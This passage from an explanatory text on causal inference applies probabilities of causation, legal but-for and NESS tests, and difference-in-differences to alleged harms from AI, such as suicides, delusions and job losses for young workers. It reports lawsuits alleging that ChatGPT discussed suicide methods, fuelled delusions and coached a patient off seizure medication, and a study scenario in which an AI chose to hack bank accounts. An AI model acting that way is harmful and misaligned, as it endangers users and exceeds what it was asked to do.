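One assumption is no confounding, which here means that the users would have had the same risk as the non-users if they had never used the chatbot. In that case, 200 of them would have had a crisis without it. The other assumption is no prevention, which means that the chatbot never prevents anyone from having a crisis. Those 200 people are then all among the 300 users who had a crisis, so the chatbot caused the other 100 crises, and the probability of necessity is 100/300, or one third.

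If p1 is the risk among the exposed, p0 the risk among the unexposed and RR the *risk ratio* p1/p0, the general formula is

PN = (p1 − p0) / p1 = (RR − 1) / RR

Here RR is 1.5, and 0.5/1.5 is again one third. This quantity is the *excess fraction*, though epidemiologists often call it the attributable fraction, which Tian and Pearl consider a misnomer. The fraction is only a comparison of two rates until someone defends the two assumptions, which Tian and Pearl complain the literature rarely states.

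A chatbot could easily violate the no-prevention assumption by talking some people out of a crisis and others into one. The two risks then no longer settle the answer, just as a trial couldn't show whether the medicine had helped Ann. Each row of this table fits the same data, with 300 crises per 100,000 people who use the chatbot and 200 per 100,000 who don't:

| Crises the chatbot prevents | Crises that happen either way | Crises the chatbot causes | Probability of necessity |
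|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | 1/2 |
| 200 | 0 | 300 | 1 |

Tian and Pearl show that without the no-prevention assumption, the rates support only the bounds

max(0, p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1

which in this example run from one third to 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the two risks add up to more than 100%, so for a rare harm the rates can never rule out that the exposure caused every case. There is an awkward consequence. Given the same two rates, the more crises a chatbot prevents, the more likely it is to have caused the ones that happened. Even a chatbot with no effect on the overall rate might have caused every crisis among its users, if it prevented equally many.

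More information can narrow the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses measured characteristics of the people in a study, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of which variables influence which.

The probability of necessity can be high even when the chatbot endangers few people. Tian and Pearl define the *probability of sufficiency* as the chance that someone who stayed well as a non-user would have had a crisis if she had used the chatbot. If there is no confounding and the chatbot never prevents a crisis, this probability is (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0), or about 1 in 1,000 here. A developer who points out that millions of people use its product safely is giving evidence that the probability of sufficiency is low. A plaintiff can accept that evidence and still be right that she would not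 have had a crisis without the product.

### Why courts look for a doubled risk

In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often read as a probability above 50%. The excess fraction is above 50% exactly when the risk ratio is above 2. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, and they call this a conservative reading of the standard. If there is no confounding, a ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above 50%. But the probability can also exceed 50% when the ratio is lower. In the table the ratio is only 1.5, and the probability would still exceed 50% if the chatbot prevented more than 50 crises.

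The rule gives judges a clear cutoff and excludes claims that rest on a weak association. If a court knew only that a plaintiff was exposed and fell ill, the risk ratio would be most of its evidence about the cause.

Courts usually know much more than that. The excess fraction is an average over everyone who was exposed and harmed, so it works better as the starting odds for process tracing than as a verdict. If it is one third, the starting odds that the chatbot was necessary for her crisis are 1 to 2. Suppose her messages contain a trace that had an 80% chance of appearing if the chatbot was necessary and a 20% chance if the crisis was coming anyway. The trace multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4, which raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, although the risk ratio among users in general is still 1.5.

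The average can also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose 180 of the 300 crises happen to users with a history of depression, and 160 of those would have happened anyway. The other 120 happen to users without that history, and 40 of those would have happened anyway. The probability of necessity is 20/180, or 11%, for someone with a history of depression and 80/120, or 67%, for someone without one.

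This gives defendants a reason to bring up a plaintiff's psychiatric history. But the history lowers the probability that the chatbot caused the harm only if the chatbot adds relatively little to a risk that was already high. If the chatbot multiplied everyone's risk by 1.5, the probability would be one third with or without a history. If it multiplied vulnerable people's risk by more than other people's, a history would raise the probability.

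Timing is a problem too. Suppose a chatbot brings forward to March a suicide that would otherwise have happened in November. A study that counts deaths over the whole year records one death either way, so the case adds nothing to the excess fraction, although the person lost eight months of life. (Over a long enough study everyone dies, and the risk ratio for death is 1 whatever the exposure did.)

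Any fixed threshold also leads to very different outcomes for nearly identical products. At a risk ratio of 1.9, no injured user could win, even though the product caused 47% of the injuries. At 2.1, all of them could win, including the 48% whose injuries would have happened anyway.

### When users differ from non-users

Confounding can cause larger errors than any of this. In the example of the harmless chatbot that attracted distressed people, 46 of 10,000 users had crises, compared with 19 of 10,000 non-users. The risk ratio is 2.4 and the excess fraction is 59%, so all 46 users would meet the doubled-risk rule even though the chatbot caused none of their crises.

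Tian and Pearl give a correction. Let q be the risk that the whole population, users and non-users together, would have had if nobody had used the chatbot. If the chatbot never prevents a crisis,

PN = (p1 − p0) / p1 + (p0 − q) / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

In this example, q is 65/20,000, because the same 65 crises would have happened anyway, and P(X = 1, Y = 1) is 46/20,000. The added term is therefore −59%, which lowers the probability of necessity to 0.

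The analyst has to learn q from another source, such as an experiment. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a painkiller to show how much an experiment and an observational study can reveal together. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Outside the trial, where patients choose whether to take the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. The trial alone suggests an excess fraction of 12.5%, while in the observational data the drug appears to prevent deaths.

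Together, the trial and the data on patients outside it imply that the drug killed both of the users who died. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 patients outside it would have died if none had taken the drug. Among those patients, 28 non-users did die, so every user would have lived without the drug. Non-users accounted for so many of the deaths because terminally ill patients had been avoiding the drug.

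That certainty depends on the exact death rate in the trial. If 15 in 1,000 had died without the drug instead of 14, 30 deaths would be expected without it, the two users who died could have been among them, and the probability that the drug killed them could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers and that the calculation ignores sampling error. A comparable trial for chatbots and suicide would need an enormous number of participants, because suicide is rare.

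### Two causes that were each enough

The probability of necessity is a numerical version of the but-for test, so it fails where that test fails. Suppose a man with epilepsy asks two chatbots on the same evening whether he can stop taking his medicine. Both say yes, and either answer alone would have convinced him. He stops and has a fatal seizure. Neither answer passes the but-for test, just as neither reactor fault did when either would have been enough, so each answer has a probability of necessity of zero.

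The legal scholar Richard Wright's *NESS test* (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set") deals with such cases. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough for the harm, and if the set would not have been enough without it. One such set contains the first chatbot's answer, the man's trust in it, his epilepsy and the absence of anyone who might have stopped him. Without the answer, the other conditions in that set would not have been enough to cause his death, so the answer was a cause. By the same reasoning, the second chatbot's answer was also a cause.

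The set can include only things that actually happened. If the man threw away his pills after reading the first chatbot's answer and never read the second's, the second chatbot was not a cause. But the first chatbot would still not count as a cause under the but-for test, because the second answer was already on his screen.

The NESS test counts many conditions as causes. The man's epilepsy and his owning a phone both qualify, so a court needs some further reason, such as negligence, to single out a chatbot. The test also requires knowing which conditions were together sufficient for the harm. A toxicologist can often identify them for a poison, but nobody knows a set of conditions that always produces a suicide or a delusion.

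Still, the test shows that the excess fraction can leave out cases in which the chatbot was a cause. The chatbot may have caused some of the 200 crises that would have happened anyway, with something else causing them if it hadn't. It would then be a cause in more than 100 of the 300 cases, but the two rates would be the same whether there were no such cases among the 200 or all of them were.

### What the chatbot lawsuits allege

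In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT worked to displace his ties to his family and was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025.

OpenAI answered that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that Adam had told the chatbot about risk factors going back several years, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI said his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and accused him of breaking its terms of service. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

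If the sealed logs confirm that Adam's suicidal thoughts began years earlier, that history makes it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, unless it also made him more susceptible to ChatGPT's influence. OpenAI's separate argument about misuse concerns who should answer for the death. Misuse doesn't change the probability that he would have died anyway, because a death can depend on a conversation that broke the rules as much as on one that followed them. The referrals to help show that ChatGPT often gave the right advice, but they don't show the effect of its other answers.

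Many more suits have followed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the number had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

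LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation named long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. Their account of his past is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's account of Adam's. If this is right, Mathias is less likely to have died without ChatGPT. But this is the family's description of what the police found, and a factor can contribute to a death that would have happened anyway.

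His father also told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions. Mathias had written about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. How strongly this overlap suggests that ChatGPT influenced him depends on who used the words first, since he may have picked them up from ChatGPT or brought them to it from his reading.

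Some plaintiffs were already ill. A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Whether ChatGPT caused his harm depends on how the court defines that harm. The chatbot can't have caused a disorder he already had, but he might not have made the attempt without it.

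The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a federal suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The plaintiffs claim that the harm would not have happened but for ChatGPT, and they also describe the killer, Stein-Erik Soelberg, as "more than ready to believe" the delusions. These statements are consistent, because his readiness and the chatbot's answers could both have been necessary for the harm.

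Bowen Wan had epilepsy, and her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule that took her off her seizure medicine in about 25 days, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The medical examiner reportedly recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A but-for claim requires showing that she would have kept taking the medicine without the schedule and that the medicine would have kept her alive. In general, if two links in a causal chain are each 70% likely, the second given the first, the whole chain is 49% likely, just short of the legal standard.

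Relatives, survivors and public bodies have filed 41 suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the police after its safety system flagged the killer's account. A warning would have mattered only if the police had acted on it and prevented an attack that came about eight months after OpenAI closed the account. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the killer's use had dropped to about three messages a day since November and that no message mentioned the school. Those details would weaken a claim that ChatGPT incited the attack, but they matter less to a claim about a missing warning, which depends on what OpenAI knew earlier.

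*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation. But the claims may end before a court considers it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits on two grounds that don't require a judge to decide what caused the shooting: it argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police.

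Rulings for the plaintiffs can also leave the question of cause undecided. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit, but the decision concerned its overlap with a case in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling that let an earlier suit against Character.AI and Google proceed held, by Tech Justice Law's own account, that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" Google's role. It did not establish that the allegations were true.

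A risk ratio for suicide or delusions among comparable users and non-users would help courts in all the cases about users' own deaths and illnesses, but the surveys don't provide one. Perlis and colleagues found 30% higher odds of depression among daily users. Even if AI use caused all of that increase, the excess fraction would be at most 23%.

Counting deaths also doesn't show whether a chatbot caused any of them. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK. If a population of that size had a yearly suicide risk of 10 in 100,000 without any chatbot, 30,000 people would die by suicide each year. A few dozen lawsuits could therefore arise whether the chatbot causes many deaths or none.

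### How people assign causality to an AI

If one of these cases goes to trial, a jury may have to decide what caused a death. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people make such judgements. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and the researchers varied which decisions each party had made. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome. They also answered a but-for question by rating how likely the losses would have been without that party.

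In the first study, a user told the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI 80 for causality on average and the user 42. They also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16) than without the user (38), which was consistent with their causality ratings.

In one version of the second study, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, 82 to 62, even though they thought the losses were about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI (22). Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI following orders seems to have less freedom than a person. In a third study, an AI gave the order and a human did the hacking, and the human again got the higher causality rating.

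The fourth study added a developer who had either ignored worrying safety tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions. Their causal ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated a user who had asked only for money at 25 for causality, compared with 51 from a different group that had read about a single AI, although the user did the same thing in both versions. If participants had based these ratings on what would have happened without him, the group that gave the lower rating should have thought the losses more likely to happen anyway. Instead, its average estimate was lower, at 31 compared with 41.

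Describing the AI as two parts instead of one doesn't change whether the losses depended on the user. The participants also didn't face the hardest question in the lawsuits, because the researchers had told them what each party contributed. A jury in the Raine case would have to work out whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT, while hearing two descriptions of the same chats. OpenAI's references to misuse make him resemble the user who ordered the hack, while his parents' account makes ChatGPT resemble the AI that chose to do it. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that the choice of description could change how much of a cause ChatGPT seems to be, even if jurors agreed about what would have happened without it.

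## Estimating harms across a population by regression

A court would like to know how common a harm is with and without the AI system, but users and non-users also differ in other ways. Regression is the usual way to adjust for these differences. Economists have used it most on another suspected harm of AI, the loss of jobs for young people, because payroll records cover millions of workers month by month.

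### Adjusting for measured differences

A regression predicts an outcome from several factors at once. It estimates how much the prediction changes with each factor while the others stay fixed. With an outcome Y, an exposure X and a measured confounder Z, the simplest version is

Y = a + bX + cZ + e

where b is the estimated effect of the exposure, c is the difference that goes with Z, and e is everything else.

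For the harmless chatbot that attracts distressed people, a regression of crises on chatbot use alone gives b = 0.27 percentage points. Adding distress as Z gives b = 0 and c = 0.9 points, the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk. The error from leaving out distress is

c × (average Z among the exposed − average Z among the unexposed)

Since 40% of users and 10% of non-users are distressed, the error is 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.27 points. Omitting a factor causes no error if it is unrelated to the outcome or equally common in both groups.

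### Comparing changes instead of levels

*Difference-in-differences* also accounts for some unmeasured differences between groups. It subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group, which removes any difference between them that stays constant over time.

Here is an invented example, in which employment in each group starts at 100 just before AI tools arrive.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
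|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, AI-exposed jobs | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Young workers, other jobs | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| Older workers, AI-exposed jobs | 100 | 102 | +2 |
| Older workers, other jobs | 100 | 101 | +1 |

For young workers, the difference-in-differences is −15 − (−4) = −11. For older workers, it is 2 − 1 = +1. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −12, a *triple difference*.

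The regression for the young workers is

Y_it = α_i + δ_t + β(Exposed_i × After_t) + ε_it

where Y_it is employment in group i at time t, and β comes out at −11. The terms α_i and δ_t are *fixed effects*. α_i absorbs everything constant about a group, such as the fact that software firms have always hired more graduates than building firms. δ_t absorbs whatever moves every group equally at a given time, such as a recession that hits all jobs alike. Neither absorbs a shock that arrives partway through and hits the exposed jobs harder.

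So β is the effect of AI only under the *parallel-trends assumption*, which is that without AI, employment in the exposed and unexposed jobs would have changed by the same amount:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | exposed] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | unexposed]

The left side is a counterfactual, so no data can confirm it. In the example, the assumption is that young people's employment in exposed jobs would have fallen to 96 without AI. If it would have fallen to 90 for some other reason, AI's effect was −5. The triple difference relaxes the assumption somewhat, because it allows for other problems in exposed jobs as long as they affected young and older workers equally.

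Difference-in-differences also requires that AI not affect the comparison group. Suppose AI destroys no jobs but moves 5 in every 100 young workers from exposed jobs to jobs in the comparison group. If the two groups are the same size, the exposed group falls by 5, the comparison group rises by 5, and the difference-in-differences is −10, even though AI has put nobody out of work.

An *event study* replaces the single "after" with a separate coefficient for each period, measured against a baseline period k = 0:

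Y_it = α_i + δ_t + Σ_{k≠0} β_k(Exposed_i × 1{t = k}) + ε_it

The indicator 1{t = k} is 1 in period k and 0 otherwise. If the groups' outcomes were moving in parallel before AI arrived, the coefficients for those early periods should be close to zero. The later coefficients show when a gap between the groups opened and whether it kept growing.

### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first released it in August 2025 and have since extended it to June 2026. The study uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

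The records don't show which of these employees or their employers used AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on existing ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could help with. They use these ratings, which are based partly on GPT-4's estimates, to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

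The 19% comes from comparing growth rates, without a regression. Earlier versions of the study led with a regression that had a fixed effect for every firm in every month, which absorbs any shock that hits all of a firm's jobs equally, such as a lost contract. That regression gave a 13% relative decline in data to July 2025 and 16% in data to September 2025, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the 19%. When measured by comparing growth rates, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has since grown by four points. The regression estimates were also more sensitive than the growth-rate gap to how the researchers cleaned the data and matched job titles.

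The revision also includes regressions of each occupation's employment growth on its exposure group. The outcome is already a change over time, so comparing it between groups gives a difference-in-differences estimate. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

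| What the regression adjusts for | Gap in employment growth (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

With all three adjustments (the last row), the estimate is no longer statistically significant, but this isn't evidence that AI had no effect. The estimate's range includes both zero and the unadjusted −17.9, so the data are consistent with either.

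Two other results bear on the cause. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate. The declines are also concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in this automating use goes with about 10 points less employment growth, while use that complements a worker's own effort shows no significant link. This is a side prediction of the kind Collier recommends, and most rival explanations don't obviously make it.

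Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say that they have not estimated a causal effect.

### Rival explanations

Employment in exposed jobs was already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those 30 points only reversed the pandemic rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the whole decline were such a reversal, it should have stopped once the gap returned to its 2018–2019 level, which happened by November 2022. The decline continued for more than three years after that. This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, though a different shock could have started to lower relative employment in exposed jobs at around the same time.

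The start date is a problem for the AI explanation too. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that only 3.7% of American firms said they used AI in September 2023, so it is hard to see how AI could have changed hiring much before then. ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the Canaries researchers loosened their dating, allowing that meaningful effects may have begun anywhere from 2022 to 2024. The wider range is more realistic, but it makes the explanation harder to refute because more start dates are now consistent with it.

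Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity is the weak point because it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

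Technology companies hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes tech employment as expanding sharply in the early 2020s and softening since. But only about one in ten young graduates works in tech, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude either computer occupations or technology firms.

A general hiring freeze is harder to rule out. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start work at 22 or later, and a freeze would reduce employment in this age group more in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

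Adjusting for education roughly halves the estimate, from −17.9 to −9.1, and the statistics can't show which figure is better. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have become warier of recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, −9.1 is better. But language models may be best at the textbook knowledge that degrees certify. Adjusting for degrees would then remove part of AI's effect, and −17.9 would be better. The data also contain few like-for-like comparisons, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

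### Remote work or AI?

The most developed rival explanation is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. Working remotely makes it harder to supervise junior staff and harder for them to learn from colleagues, so firms that went remote may have come to prefer experienced hires. The triple difference would not separate this effect from that of AI, because remote work also hurts young workers in particular.

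Lambert and Schindler use 243 million records of new hires, assembled from online résumés, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Across occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and remote-work exposure is 0.77. They regress the share of new hires who are junior on each exposure alone and then on both together. Each coefficient is the change in that share, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

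| Units compared | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states or regions | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Occupational groups within firms | −1.59 | −0.45 | −1.88 | −1.57 |

Including remote work in the regression removes about 70% of the apparent effect of AI, while including AI removes only about 16% of the apparent effect of remote work.

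The joint regression separates the effects of AI and remote work using occupations that are high in one exposure and low in the other. Therapists and lawyers can often work from home but have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers and receptionists have to be present but do work AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs people can't do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more AI-exposed ones, which remote work can't easily explain.

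When two causes are related, a regression also tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that researchers have measured better. Lambert and Schindler measure remote work from what employers offered in adverts in 2021 and 2022, but their AI measure is a rating of what AI *could* do. They ran simulations in which AI was the only true cause and its measure contained random error. The error had to be implausibly large before the regression regularly attributed the effect to remote work. This makes random error an unlikely explanation for their result, but the simulations didn't test a rating that is systematically wrong about which jobs adopted AI. Remote work also had the larger coefficient in 22 of the 24 combinations of measures they tried. Both exceptions used an index of which jobs people could do from home, which is more like the AI rating because it also measures what is possible.

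The evidence on remote work also includes a test that doesn't depend on exposure ratings alone. Among parts of firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than those that hadn't. The same test wasn't possible for AI because no equally broad record of actual AI adoption exists.

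Other researchers also lean toward remote work, rather than AI, as the cause. The Daily Upside's *Don't blame AI for youth unemployment as low-hire, low-fire job market continues* reports an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic. The rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7%, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

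### Disagreements about data and about meaning

Lambert and Schindler's dispute with the Canaries researchers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is mainly about data. Brynjolfsson's team replicated the Lambert–Schindler regression as closely as they could on ADP payrolls, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they allowed for remote work, so the technique probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Brynjolfsson's team uses payrolls and defines "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler use résumés and define it by the seniority of the job.

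ADP's payrolls also differ from national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a range that includes zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Part of the discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which leans towards large firms. Either way, the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

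Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, appear to contradict the Canaries study outright. They use the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Graduates' unemployment always rises in summer, by nearly two percentage points, so they compare 2026 with earlier summers, and they find no spike. Their difference-in-differences also shows no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. People who want a job but aren't actively looking don't count as unemployed. Including them adds almost two percentage points to the rate but doesn't change the conclusion.

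But Fairlie and Wu measure whether graduates have a job at all, so a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a warehouse counts as employed in their comparison but as a loss in the Canaries one. Both findings could be right if AI has changed which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. Fairlie and Wu also use the previous four years as their baseline, so any harm AI had already done by then would raise the baseline and make 2026 look normal. And if AI also hurts young people without degrees, comparing graduates with them would hide some of the effect. The same objection applies to EPI's argument that AI is probably not to blame because unemployment has risen for both groups.

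Evidence from outside the United States is just as mixed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of who used AI at work to official employment records and, by Lambert and Schindler's summary, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. In Britain, Teeselink used difference-in-differences and found that firms with highly exposed workforces cut employment, mostly in junior positions. The Danish result doesn't refute the British one, because a study of people who already have jobs provides little evidence about people whom firms never hired. Lambert and Schindler's own British data are also the only data in which AI and remote work both keep a significant link to junior hiring, at least in comparisons of occupations within regions.

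Some disagreements are about how to read a single chart. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, says that Lambert and Schindler's data show junior hiring starting to fall in early 2022, and that it was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler describe the same lines as dipping in 2020–2021 and then turning downward from late 2022, to about 8 to 11 points below 2019. If Deming's 5 points is right, only about 3 to 6 points of the fall came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is still unclear how much of that later fall AI caused, because remote work continued and could also have reduced hiring.

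### Placebos, pre-trends and missing confounders

A *placebo group* is a group that the supposed cause shouldn't affect but that many rival causes would. In the Canaries study, older workers are the placebo group. For ages 35 to 40, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs is 0.1 points, compared with −17.9 for the youngest. This is strong evidence against any explanation that would have damaged exposed occupations at every age, such as falling demand for what they produce. It doesn't help rule out remote work, disrupted schooling or a hiring freeze, because these mainly affect people at the start of their careers.

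A *pre-trend test* checks whether the early coefficients in an event study are close to zero. If they aren't, as during the pandemic in the Canaries data, the parallel-trends assumption is doubtful. Passing the test shows only that the groups moved together earlier, and something new may have separated them since. For example, Lambert and Schindler saw no sign of a pre-trend in the firm-level data in *The Broken Ladder* when they entered AI exposure alone, yet most of the estimate disappeared once they included remote work. A small sample can also pass the test because its estimates are too noisy to reveal a trend.

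*Sensitivity analysis* instead calculates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result. In the invented example, suppose some other shock hit half of the exposed jobs and none of the others. To produce the whole −11, it would have had to cut young people's employment in the affected jobs by 22 points, since 22 × 0.5 = 11. People who know the industry can then say whether they have heard of a shock that large.

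Lambert and Schindler use a general version of this calculation, the *robustness value*. It is the share of the remaining variation, in both the exposure and the outcome, that a missing confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate down to zero. The value is only 1% to 3% for AI exposure considered alone and 5% to 9% for remote work. The remote-work estimate is more robust, but white-collar jobs share many other characteristics, and one of them could plausibly explain that much of the variation. The calculation also can't show whether such a characteristic exists, or whether an existing adjustment, such as the one for education, was a mistake.

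### Natural experiments

Adding more controls won't fully separate causes that arrived together in the same occupations. Researchers could separate them better using an event that changed people's exposure to AI for reasons unrelated to how they were doing. Economists call this a *natural experiment*, and the variation it creates is *quasi-random*.

For freelancers, the release of ChatGPT comes close to a natural experiment. OpenAI presumably didn't choose the date because of the market for freelance writing, and clients who hire by the job can respond within weeks, before slow trends such as remote work could have much effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online platform, which found that four months after the release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. This is better evidence about timing than the payroll studies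 have, but it is narrower, because some of the work may have moved to other platforms and freelance writers may be unusually easy to replace. The report also cites research in which demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24% after the release. A researcher who used those programmers as an unaffected comparison group for writers would therefore exaggerate the harm.

Researchers could use chatbot outages to estimate harms to mental health. For example, they can compare calls to crisis lines during an afternoon outage with calls at the same time in other weeks. But this measures the effect of suddenly losing a familiar chatbot, which may be quite different from the effect of using one for months. A delusion that developed over months won't disappear in an afternoon, and someone who relies on the chatbot for comfort may feel worse without it even if it has been bad for her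 overall.

National bans last longer. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after the privacy regulator intervened, and researchers can compare changes in Italy with changes in neighbouring countries. Some Italians got around the block, which would make any effect look smaller. A ban is useful evidence only if its timing was unrelated to the harm. If a government bans a chatbot after a run of suicides, the number of suicides will probably fall back somewhat anyway, and the ban will look effective.

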